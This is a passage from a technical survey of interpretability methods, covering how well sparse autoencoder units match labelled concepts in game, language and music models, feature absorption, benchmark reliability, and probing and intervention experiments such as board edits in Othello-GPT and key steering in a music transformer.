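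Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 units, on the same layer of the same Othello network. At default settings, the SAEs averaged from 32.5 to 1,808 active units, so differences in score could have come from sparsity instead of design. They therefore chose versions with between 184 and 260 active units, but the reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A researcher who had tried only the worst design might have concluded that the network represents the board poorly. However, Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the SAEs on the original hidden states, and Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones, so design may not explain all of the difference.

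*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE units with the network's own neurons, which the board-game study did not do, using the language model Gemma-2-2B and five sets of labelled texts. Each unit is scored by how much its activations differ between labels, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), and the scores are averaged over all units. On texts about 14 topics, the model's neurons scored 0.405, an SAE with about 16,000 units scored 0.621, and one with about 65,000 scored 0.680. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the neurons scored 0.183, the smaller SAE 0.386 and the larger SAE 0.219, so the larger SAE lost most of the smaller one's gain over the neurons.

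This score is averaged over units rather than concepts, so it can be high even when some topics have no good unit, which makes it an incomplete measure of coverage. It probably also favours SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the full score of 1 if all its activations belong to one label, which is automatically true of a unit that fires for only one text. SAE units fire much less often than ordinary neurons, so more of them are likely to get a full score this way.

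### Units in music models

Most SAE work on music uses models of recorded sound, for which exact labels are harder to obtain than for written scores. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, worked without a list of concepts. They trained TopK SAEs on MusicGen, which generates music, and discarded units active in more than 25 per cent or less than 1 per cent of tracks. They then used a language model that accepts audio to propose a name for each remaining unit from the ten tracks that activated it most.

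This starts from the unit and looks for a concept, which is the reverse of a coverage test. It can find patterns that nobody would have thought to list, and the researchers report some that have no clear counterpart in music theory. But ten strong examples show only what a unit responds to most strongly, not how many other cases of the same concept it misses, so they give little information about recall.

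*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits linear probes to the SAE units together. The probes identified pitch, divided into 66 classes, with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.87. This shows that the units jointly encode pitch, but not that any single pitch has its own unit.

In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) found that concepts rarely match just one unit. They took about 300 tags, such as genres and instruments, from an in-house list and turned each into a vector using models that place text and audio in a common space. For each tag, they usually found several SAE units whose directions were unusually close to the text vector. But small classifiers restricted to these units could barely tell whether a recording had the tag, with an AUROC of about 0.5. When Guinot and colleagues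 instead searched for a group of units that jointly reconstructed the tag's vector while staying close to real audio, the AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.8. Choosing units by their closeness to a tag's text vector can therefore mislead about how many units a concept needs, and labelled recordings are a safer basis for the choice.

Scoring musical concepts one by one also ignores how they relate to each other. If every note in a C major chord moves up by a semitone, the chord becomes C sharp major, and after twelve steps it is C major again. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, searched for units with the same relationship. They trained three SAEs on versions of the same songs that were a semitone apart and made all three use the same unit numbers at each moment. Unit 40 in the second SAE should then stand for whatever unit 40 stands for in the first, one semitone higher.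 They could follow a concept up one semitone at a time by finding the unit in the first SAE whose direction is most similar to that of unit 40 in the second.

In two music models, MuQ and MusicFM, some of these paths returned to their starting point after twelve steps. One ring corresponded to the major chords and another to the minor chords. The training encourages neighbouring units to match, but it does not require a path to close after exactly twelve steps, so the rings are fairly good evidence that the models organise chords in this way. Once a researcher has identified one or two units in a ring, they can work out the meaning of the others from their order.

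The models' representation of key was less obvious. Lin and Xia found a ring whose units respond to the chord on the fourth note of the scale. In a song in B flat major, one of these units fires when the chord is built on E flat and stays off otherwise. Suppose this chord sounds for a quarter of the time. As a detector of "this song is in B flat major", the unit has a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is at most 0.40, even with perfect precision. Coverage would give the key a poor score, although the unit has a precise meaning that depends on the key. A better list of concepts would include "the chord on the fourth note of B flat major".

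In minor keys, the ring tends to follow the major key with the same sharps and flats. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Aria, a model trained on symbolic music. Linear probes on Aria identified the key of Bach chorales, out of 18 possible keys, with up to 65.5 per cent accuracy. Treating keys with the same sharps and flats as one class raised accuracy to 83.4 per cent. Combining major and minor keys that share a home note left it at 65.3 per cent, so having fewer classes does not by itself explain the improvement. The study did not test single units, but a coverage list for Aria could include both the individual keys and these larger groups.

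## Why a coverage score can mislead

In the chess network, linear probes could read almost every piece on every square, but the best single SAE units matched those pieces far less well. Such a gap can arise because the SAE learned a poor dictionary, the researchers listed the wrong concepts, or the network represents the concepts in a form that no single unit could match. A high score can also mislead if the best unit matches the concept only by chance.

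### Absorption and splitting

The first letter of a word is a convenient test concept because its labels are unambiguous. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B with a unit that seems to detect words starting with S. The unit has an F1 of 0.81 and fires on most such words, but it stays off for "short". A different unit, which detects variants of "short", fires instead, an effect the paper calls *feature absorption*.

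The "short" unit's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main unit's does. But on the word "short", the "short" unit fires about five times as strongly as the main unit, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers switched this unit off, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped far more than when they switched off any other unit. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction, switching the unit off had almost no effect.

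Training produces this arrangement because of the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions, the hidden state for "short" is their sum. As in the two-bit example, one active unit that points along the sum has a lower penalty than two active units. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has a main unit that is active on every S word except "short".

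Absorption can occur whenever a specific concept implies a general one. In a toy version with four known directions, the general concept was present in 25 per cent of cases and the specific one in 5 per cent, always alongside it. The SAE's unit for the general concept switched off whenever the specific concept was present, so its recall was 0.8 and its F1 about 0.89, even though the data contained the general concept as a perfectly clean direction. Chess has many such pairs of concepts. For example, "White has castled behind a knight on f3" implies "there is a knight on f3". If a unit for the castled position absorbed the knight concept, the knight unit would stay off in some very common positions.

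Splitting is less harmful. In another SAE, one unit fired on words starting with a lower-case l and another on words starting with a capital L. A k-sparse probe detects the split because its F1 score jumps when k rises from 1 to 2. The paper counts a split when adding a unit to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03.

That probe may not find absorption, since each absorbing unit may account for only one word. A better test is to list the cases that a linear probe gets right but where none of the main units fire, then check which units do. The paper counts a miss as absorption if one unit affects the model's answer far more than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's. By this measure, the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because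 it leaves out cases where the main unit fires weakly or where absorption is spread across several units. Researchers who look only at a unit's top-activating examples would not notice absorption, because the absorbed cases are not among them.

### Dictionaries with random parts

An SAE can also reconstruct hidden states well without finding the concepts they consist of. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial hidden states of 100 numbers. Each state was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, and some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. They trained four SAE designs with the right number of units and the right target number of active units. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK,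 recovered 43 per cent.

The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions. Coverage gives rare and common piece placements equal weight, so a low average may be due to the rare ones. Plotting each concept's F1 against its frequency, next to the F1 of an always-on unit, would show whether it is. Recovery also depended on the SAE's design. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered 3. A researcher who tried only one design could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the data.

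We have no list of the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version froze the directions used for reconstruction. Another froze each unit's input weights, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above.

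The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the ordinary ones. With one design, they explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAEs. With another, they scored 0.88 on a test of whether a language model can describe what a unit responds to, while the ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. They also did at least as well as the ordinary SAEs on a test of editing facts. The fully frozen SAEs were clearly worse at editing and at reconstruction, where they explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance.

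The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it may sound, because training can still move each unit a long way towards something meaningful. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point.

The version with frozen weighted sums is the most relevant to coverage, because coverage depends only on when the units fire. In a test that used the best single unit to classify concepts such as a person's profession, this version had an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Units with random weights therefore achieved three-quarters of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of units, some random sum will correlate with almost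 any broad concept. A coverage score should appear next to the score of an SAE of the same size with frozen random weights. This baseline measures what the SAE's training adds, whereas an SAE on an untrained network measures what the network's training adds.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against SAEs than this description suggests, because the dictionaries themselves failed.

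### Unreliable benchmarks and unstable units

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores through training, and, where possible, compared them with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

Two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the units for one class damages a probe for that class more than probes for related classes. Spurious correlation removal measures whether switching off units removes a probe's bias. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On the artificial data, spurious correlation removal also scored a perfect dictionary lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.

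Sparse probing with one unit, the test most like coverage, did better. Chanin checked it on concepts that the artificial dictionaries had room to represent and on rarer ones that they did not. Its correlation with true quality was 0.70 for the first group and 0.01 for the second, which is roughly what a good test should produce. But the standard version uses only five datasets, and its results varied so much between runs that two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets reduced that threshold to 0.004.

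Coverage scores also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and a different variant scored highest on the standard one-unit test each time. A small difference in coverage between two designs is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the researchers have trained each design several times.

Even two SAEs with the same score may not contain the same units. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of text and compared their units with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the units one to one, first by the weights that determine when a unit fires and then by its direction. A unit counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

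| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Over the same range, the accuracy of the best single unit barely changed, and it was sometimes higher with less data. Matched units can also represent different concepts. In one pair, a unit for medical words matched a reference unit for mathematical expressions and code.

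However, a second run on 500 million tokens might also differ from the reference SAE, which is not itself ground truth. Chanin cites earlier work that found only about 30 per cent of units in common between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the 28.9 per cent may reflect chance in training as much as the amount of data. The figures could also be too high if the runs started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that they did, because both units in each pair have the same index, out of thousands.

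Retraining the SAE with a new seed is a simple check. If the same concepts score well again, the coverage result is stable. If the best-scoring unit for each concept also matches, a researcher can make claims about individual units as well as the average.

### The list of concepts

A coverage test can find only the concepts on its list, and a small mistake in the labels can hide a unit that tracks a concept perfectly. Suppose a unit in Othello-GPT fires exactly when the disc on a given square belongs to the player to move. Its F1 is 1 if the label is "mine". If the label is "black", the unit is right on black's turns and wrong on white's, so its precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.5, barely better than the F1 of 0.42 that an always-on unit would get.

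To look for gaps in the list, a researcher can find units that fire often but match no listed concept, then examine the positions where they fire. This might reveal units for diagonal patterns of discs, which a list of single squares leaves out. Any concept added this way needs to be scored on new games, because the researcher chose it to fit the old ones.

A long list of concepts and a large dictionary also make accidental matches more likely. Suppose a concept is true at 10 of 1,000 positions, and each of 8,192 units fires at 10 positions chosen at random. Most units won't fire at any of the concept's positions. But the chance that at least one unit fires at three or more of them is about 50%, and that unit would have an F1 of at least 0.30. On new positions, its expected F1 would be about 0.01.

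The remedy is to divide the games into two sets. The researcher uses the first set to find each unit's maximum activation and to choose the best unit and threshold for each concept, then scores those choices unchanged on the second. Both sets need enough positions where the concept is true. With only three such positions in the second set, the F1 score is mostly noise, even though those games played no part in the choices.

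Testing on new games rules out units that scored well by chance, but not units that rely on a shortcut. The units that detected check by its plus sign would have passed this test, because new games contain plus signs too. To detect units that rely on the move number, a researcher can use the same control as for probes and shuffle the labels among positions at the same move number. If a unit for the knight on f3 scores 0.6 on the real labels and 0.55 on the shuffled ones, it mostly detects the stage of the game at which a knight usually stands there.

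### Concepts that no single unit should match

Measuring coverage assumes that each concept should have its own unit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts instead lie along curves or surfaces, which they call *manifolds*. They found manifolds for temperatures, colours, years and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B.

An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. In *capture*, a few units span the space that contains the curve, and the same units fire for every point on it. In *tiling*, each unit responds to one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call a mixture *dilution* when many redundant units overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

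A dictionary can reconstruct every concept exactly with fewer units and still have lower coverage. In the earlier example, the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle. If we number them from 0 to 6, two units with activations 1 + cos(2πk/7) and 1 + sin(2πk/7), plus a suitable constant vector, reconstruct every day k exactly. Even with the best threshold for each day, their coverage of the seven days is only about 0.62. A dictionary with one unit per day would have a coverage of 1 and half the average sparsity penalty, so training with this penalty tends to split the circle into separate units for each day.

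Breaking a curve into pieces does not guarantee high coverage either, because the pieces may not match the labels. For calendar years, most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues tested had some units that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Over a century, a unit that fires for every year ending in 7 has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1 for the label "the year is 1987", so its F1 is 0.18. A perfect unit for the 1980s gets the same score, but the two units together identify 1987 exactly.

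Across five SAE designs on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that no small group of units was enough to reconstruct these curves. The reconstruction kept improving as they added units well past the number of dimensions the curves occupied, a pattern they call dilution.

They then looked for groups of units without using concept labels. For each unit i, let sᵢ be +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. They fitted the model

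p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of units. The number hᵢ accounts for how often unit i fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two units tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured curves should produce mostly positive values, and tiled curves strongly negative ones, so a strong link of either sign can reveal a group. The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison that favoured it over simpler measures used only three units for each of three known concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of grouping a workaround.

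A researcher can check for the same problem in a coverage test by plotting each unit's activation against the concept's value. A row of overlapping humps indicates tiling, and a regression on the whole group then shows how well the units represent the concept together.

A single unit can also fail to capture a concept that lies on a straight line. Suppose a hidden state represents an Othello square by one number: +1 for the current player's disc, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. One threshold can pick out either player's discs, but no single threshold can pick out the empty squares, because they lie in the middle. A linear probe that compares three scores can still identify them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues explain in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) that standard ReLU units can only cut the space along a flat boundary, while TopK units pick out wedges.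 In tests with artificial clusters, ReLU units had low F1 scores for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the others. A new design whose units respond to the distance from a learned point scored well on it. If a concept's coverage rises sharply with such a design, the earlier low score was probably due to the shape of the regions the original units could pick out.

### Concepts that unfold over time

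Standard SAEs also treat each position in a sequence separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that concepts at different positions are independent and that about the same number are active at each position. Neither assumption is true of language models. In the models examined, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a hidden state, and hidden states became more complex as the text went on. The paper also proves that if an SAE reconstructs hidden states accurately but is limited to too few active units for the complexity of the data, some neighbouring hidden states must activate different sets of units.

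One alternative to a standard SAE first predicts part of each hidden state from the preceding ones, then applies an SAE only to the remainder. On stories, the predicted part was much more similar for two words from the same event than for words from different events, while standard SAEs mostly grouped words by their identity. The predicted part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the standard SAEs.

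Assuming independence during SAE training could matter for lasting concepts, such as a knight staying on f3 for thirty moves in chess, but it doesn't stop a unit from staying active. If the hidden state contains the same direction at every move, a standard SAE can activate the same unit each time. To test whether it does, a researcher can compute recall separately for positions just after the knight arrives and positions much later. If recall falls with time while a linear probe remains accurate, the SAE has split a lasting concept into stages.

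### The dispute over single directions

Coverage is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the view that a hidden state is a sum of directions, each of which stands for one concept. In his 2024 essay *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind criticises the strongest form of this view. He accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions, but argues that it doesn't follow that everything a network does can be broken down into such concepts. Some of a network's knowledge may be tacit, like the tendency of Dennett's chess program to bring its queen out early.

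In the board-game results, linear probes found a direction for nearly every piece on every square, so the SAEs missed directions that exist. Their low coverage therefore supports Smith's doubts less than it might seem to. His argument is stronger for strategy and habits, which may not have directions at all. Coverage cannot show whether they do, because a low score could always mean that the dictionary missed them.

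Probing has led to a similar dispute. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE units did worse than logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind team that included Smith and Neel Nanda reported similar results on a safety-related task. Nanda took this as evidence against SAEs, since a complete and clear breakdown of the hidden states should have produced better probes.

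Sam Marks, who co-wrote the chess and Othello coverage study, objected that even a perfect SAE might not pass this test. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. An ordinary probe can use every number in the hidden state, so it may perform better even if the SAE has found all the right concepts.

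Marks is right that a dictionary can lose to an ordinary probe without being bad, but his objection is much weaker when the target is a concept that a perfect dictionary would contain. If a network has a direction for "starts with S", a perfect SAE should have a unit that detects it on every S word. The SAEs in the absorption study had no such unit.

Bhalla and colleagues offer another defence, suggesting that many negative results, including unstable units and unreliable steering, reflect a mismatch between curved concepts and single directions. This may well explain some of the failures, but not all. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data entirely from single directions, and three of the four designs still missed most of them. Absorption also occurred in the toy model, which contained only perpendicular directions.

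### What high and low coverage license

Suppose a unit chosen on one set of games detects a knight on f3 in another set with an F1 of 0.95, while the control labels, the frozen random SAE and the untrained network all score far lower. We can then say that this layer represents the knight in a form a single unit can detect, and that the SAE found it without labels. The unit can serve as a detector on similar games once someone has examined its misses. But another SAE might not contain the same unit, and the network might not use the knight's direction.

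A low coverage score, such as an F1 of 0.3, shows only that this SAE has no good single unit for the label, which isn't enough to call the concept implicit. The next step is to fit a linear probe to the same hidden states. If that probe succeeds, the concept is explicit in linear form, and a k-sparse probe can show whether a few units share it. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the labels may be wrong or the concept may lie on a curve.

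## Intervening to see whether the model uses the concept

A linear probe on a chess network's hidden states, or even a single hidden unit, may perfectly indicate whether there is a knight on f3 although the network doesn't use that information to predict moves. To find out whether the predictions depend on the concept, a researcher has to change the hidden state and run the rest of the network.

### Readable but not needed

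Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that doesn't help with their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They put every main verb in one version of the training data in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose an answer. They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences, using different verbs to train and test the probes. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 per cent when the network was trained on the past-tense data and 82.9 per cent when it was trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Results were similar for probes that predicted whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

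Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another model had learned. With random initial vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, but was still above chance and almost the same for both kinds of training data.

The past-tense data was not perfectly controlled, because the rules that selected it agreed with the standard tense labels only 89 per cent of the time. A second experiment avoids this problem. Networks predicted whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse when the network's hidden state was smaller, so networks with spare capacity may simply retain more of their input.

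### Three ways to change a hidden state

The two-bit example illustrates the main interventions. In the mixed arrangement, the hidden state is h = ((a + x)/√2, (a − x)/√2). The value x lies along the direction u = (1, −1)/√2, because the weighted sum h·u equals x.

To *erase* x, a researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

This leaves (a/√2, a/√2), which contains a but not x. If erasing this direction makes the network do much worse at its task, and erasing a random direction does not, the network was using this direction.

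To *write* a new value v, the researcher replaces the old value instead of removing it:

h′ = h + (v − h·u)u

Many researchers add a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αu, which is called steering. This raises or lowers the value without setting it to a chosen level.

To *swap*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and moves the source's value into the base's hidden state:

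h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·u)u

Researchers can also swap the whole hidden state at one position, which they call activation patching.

If the last layer predicts from a alone, none of these changes affects the output. If the output depends on x, writing and swapping should change it predictably. Erasing is harder to interpret because it sets x to 0, a value that never occurs in normal use, and the rest of the network may respond unpredictably.

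A swap can also test a whole hypothesis about how the network works. Suppose a network reads three bits and reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The hypothesis is that after two bits it stores "odd" or "even" and then updates this value with the third bit. Let the base be 101 and the source 110. After two bits, the base has the value "odd" and the source has "even". If the researcher moves "even" into the base, the third bit should change it to "odd", although the right answer for 101 is "even". The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) measures how often such predictions come true:

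IIA = the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap

A swap that has no effect on the network's output can still score well. In half of all random pairs, the two inputs have the same stored value, so the swap does not change the algorithm's answer and an accurate network gets these pairs right anyway. Pairs whose answer should change are better scored separately.

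Swapping the whole hidden state can also succeed for trivial reasons. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) swapped it at one position in the last layer of a 24-layer Mamba network. The output moved all the way to the source's answer, which was guaranteed because nothing after that layer uses the rest of the sequence. Swapping one layer earlier closed 97.5 per cent of the gap between the two outputs on an odd-or-even task. This result is more informative because the remaining layer still had access to the base's history. But a full swap carries over everything in the hidden state, so it shows where the answer is available without identifying which concept carries it.

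### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Changing the colour of one disc in Othello can change which moves are legal. If a row contains one of the current player's discs, then an opponent's disc, then an empty square, the player can move to the empty square. If the middle disc belonged to the player instead, that row would no longer allow the move.

Li and colleagues intervened on Othello-GPT to test whether its predictions depend on the board that their nonlinear probes had found. They picked a board position and a square, and adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to the opposite colour. Later layers can restore the old board from information at earlier points in the move sequence, so they repeated the edit at every layer from a middle one upwards. They then worked out the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's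 most likely moves, and counted the legal moves missing from that set and the illegal ones in it.

The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards, and its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. Li and colleagues also tested boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the network can't have memorized their legal moves from similar games.

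The edits are strong evidence that the network uses the board, because Li and colleagues fitted the probe to the board rather than to the network's predictions, so nothing in the procedure favored edits that made the right moves likely. But a nonlinear probe can guide the edits in complicated ways, so the result does not show in what form the network uses the board.

Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit. They pushed the hidden state along the directions that their linear probes had found for "mine" and "yours". Errors averaged about 0.1, roughly as low as with the nonlinear method. They could also remove a disc by pushing towards "empty". The rest of the network therefore responds to the same linear representation that the probe detects, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

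### Why erasing one direction is a poor test of necessity

A network may still need a concept even if erasing the direction that a probe has found barely reduces accuracy, though researchers often take a small loss as a sign that it does not. Jiang gives the example of a hidden state that stores a bit y twice, as (y, y), with a probe that reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y). Accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy, but does not change if it uses the second. In both cases a new probe can still read y perfectly, so the network has not had to work without y.

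Jiang tested this on three tasks in which a network has to keep track of a state:

- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Brackets:** how many brackets are currently open.
- **Permutations:** the current order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, with six possible orders.

Jiang trained four copies of each of five types of network on each task. Every network had four layers and 128 numbers in its hidden state. After erasing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after erasure for a transformer on brackets, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after for a Mamba network on parity.

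The effect on the networks' own accuracy varied far more. The erasure lowered the transformer's accuracy on brackets by close to a third, but it lowered no network's accuracy on parity or permutations by more than 4.9 per cent. An appendix gives losses of 19 and 32 per cent for two networks on parity, and it is unclear why. The refitted probes show that the number of open brackets and the parity were both still available after the erasure, so it is wrong to read these results in the usual way, as evidence that the networks needed the number of open brackets but not the parity.

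Jiang concludes that neither a large loss nor a small one shows whether a network needs the concept. This is right, but a large loss is still more informative than a small one, which shows almost nothing. If intervening on random directions does little harm, a large loss shows that the network was using that direction.

A better test is to erase the probe's direction, fit a new probe, erase its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) combined this procedure with a measurement of the model's behaviour and called the combination *amnesic probing*. Jiang later ran it, erasing at most 100 directions, and compared each result with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. In the table, a loss of 1 means the network's accuracy fell to chance.

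| Task and network | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random directions | Loss, full erasure | Loss, equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
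| Brackets, LSTM | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

On parity and permutations, the loss after full erasure was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, although erasing a single direction had seemed harmless. On brackets, full erasure removes most of the layer, and erasing random directions instead also does great damage, so the columns for 32 directions give a fairer comparison. In those columns, the transformer's result remains strong, but the LSTM's is weaker.

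The parity and permutation results may be less impressive than they look, because in nearly all of those networks Jiang erased the directions at the last layer, after which little remains except the output layer. Like a linear probe, an output layer usually computes a weighted sum, often after a step that normalises the hidden state. Once no linear probe can recover the parity, the output layer can hardly recover it either, so a large loss was almost inevitable. The bracket results come from earlier layers and are more informative about how the network computes its answer, but the probes there never fell to chance.

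One Mamba network is puzzling for the same reason. It still solved the task after 23 erasures, when a probe could read parity with an accuracy of only 0.514. The procedure removes only what linear probes can read, so parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the normalisation step made usable. Jiang notes that nobody has a reliable way to erase everything nonlinear probes can read.

Concepts are also harder to erase from larger networks. Jiang trained two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity and erased up to 256 of the 768 directions. Pythia lost 0.71 of its accuracy and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 when random directions were erased. But probes could still do better than chance, and across all the pretrained networks only 4 of 16 erasures were complete.

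A researcher who intervenes only at the layer where a probe is most accurate could miss the layer where the network is most sensitive. In Pythia-160M, probes for the number of open brackets were most accurate at the last of the twelve layers. But erasing a single direction reduced accuracy the most four layers earlier, by about 30 points.

The probe and the edit must also apply to the same vector, which software does not guarantee. A Mamba layer returns its result in two parts that must be added together. Jiang found that using only one part gives a vector that differs from the true hidden state by 31 per cent in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at either end.

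### Steering the harmony of a chorale

Music allows the same kind of test as the Othello edits, because music theory predicts which chord should follow if a model's representation of the key changes. Silberschein and colleagues studied how Aria, the symbolic music transformer, completes cadences (short closing formulas) in Bach chorales. In a major key, the chord on the fifth note of the scale usually leads to the chord on the first, called the tonic. In C major, for example, a G major chord leads to C major.

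They cut each chorale off just before the final chord and lowered one note by a semitone, which turned the chord on the fifth note of the scale from major to minor. They did this for 184 cadences in major keys and 91 in minor keys, and had Aria continue each version three times. In the major-key chorales, the share of continuations that went to the tonic fell from 87.5 to 51.4 per cent.

To find where this difference arises inside Aria, they swapped the hidden state at the last position of the altered chorale into the original, one layer at a time. They scored the swaps with a version of IIA that depends only on the first note Aria generates. A swap succeeds if the note belongs only to the chord that follows the altered version, and fails if it belongs only to the chord that follows the original. For example, if the altered version leads to A minor (A, C, E) and the original to C major (C,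 E, G), an A is a success and a G is a failure. All other notes, including the shared C and E, are left out, so the score may rest on a small part of the data.

The swap had little effect in the first six layers, but its effect grew steadily from around layer 6 onward. Silberschein and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out the harmony gradually. The start of the growth does suggest this, but a large effect in the last layers is almost inevitable because, as in Jiang's last-layer swap, almost nothing after the swap could restore the original answer.

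Linear probes identified the mode, major or minor, with up to 82.1 per cent accuracy around layers 8 and 9. The key probe did best at layer 15, with 65.5 per cent accuracy over 18 keys. Silberschein and colleagues compare these scores with chance levels of 50 and 5.6 per cent, which assume that all classes are equally common. If two-thirds of the probe's data were in major keys, as is true of the cadences, a probe that always answered "major" would be right 67 per cent of the time, which would make the mode score much less impressive.

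To steer the model from one key to another, they then subtracted the probe's weights for the first key from its weights for the second and added a multiple of the result to the hidden states in layers 11 to 15. For mode, they did the same in layers 5 to 10. All of the test chorales were in major keys, and without steering 81 per cent of the continuations went to the tonic.

A push towards the relative minor, the minor key with the same sharps and flats (A minor for C major), should make the chord on the sixth note of the original scale more likely, because that chord is the tonic of the new key. After this push, 32 per cent of continuations went to that chord. A push towards the parallel minor, such as from C major to C minor, should lead to the minor version of the original tonic chord, and 57 per cent of continuations went to that chord. A push at layer 12 alone redirected 76 of 118 cases.

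Steering the mode had a different result. Continuations that went to the tonic fell from 110 to 58, but the rest spread over many chords without concentrating on any.

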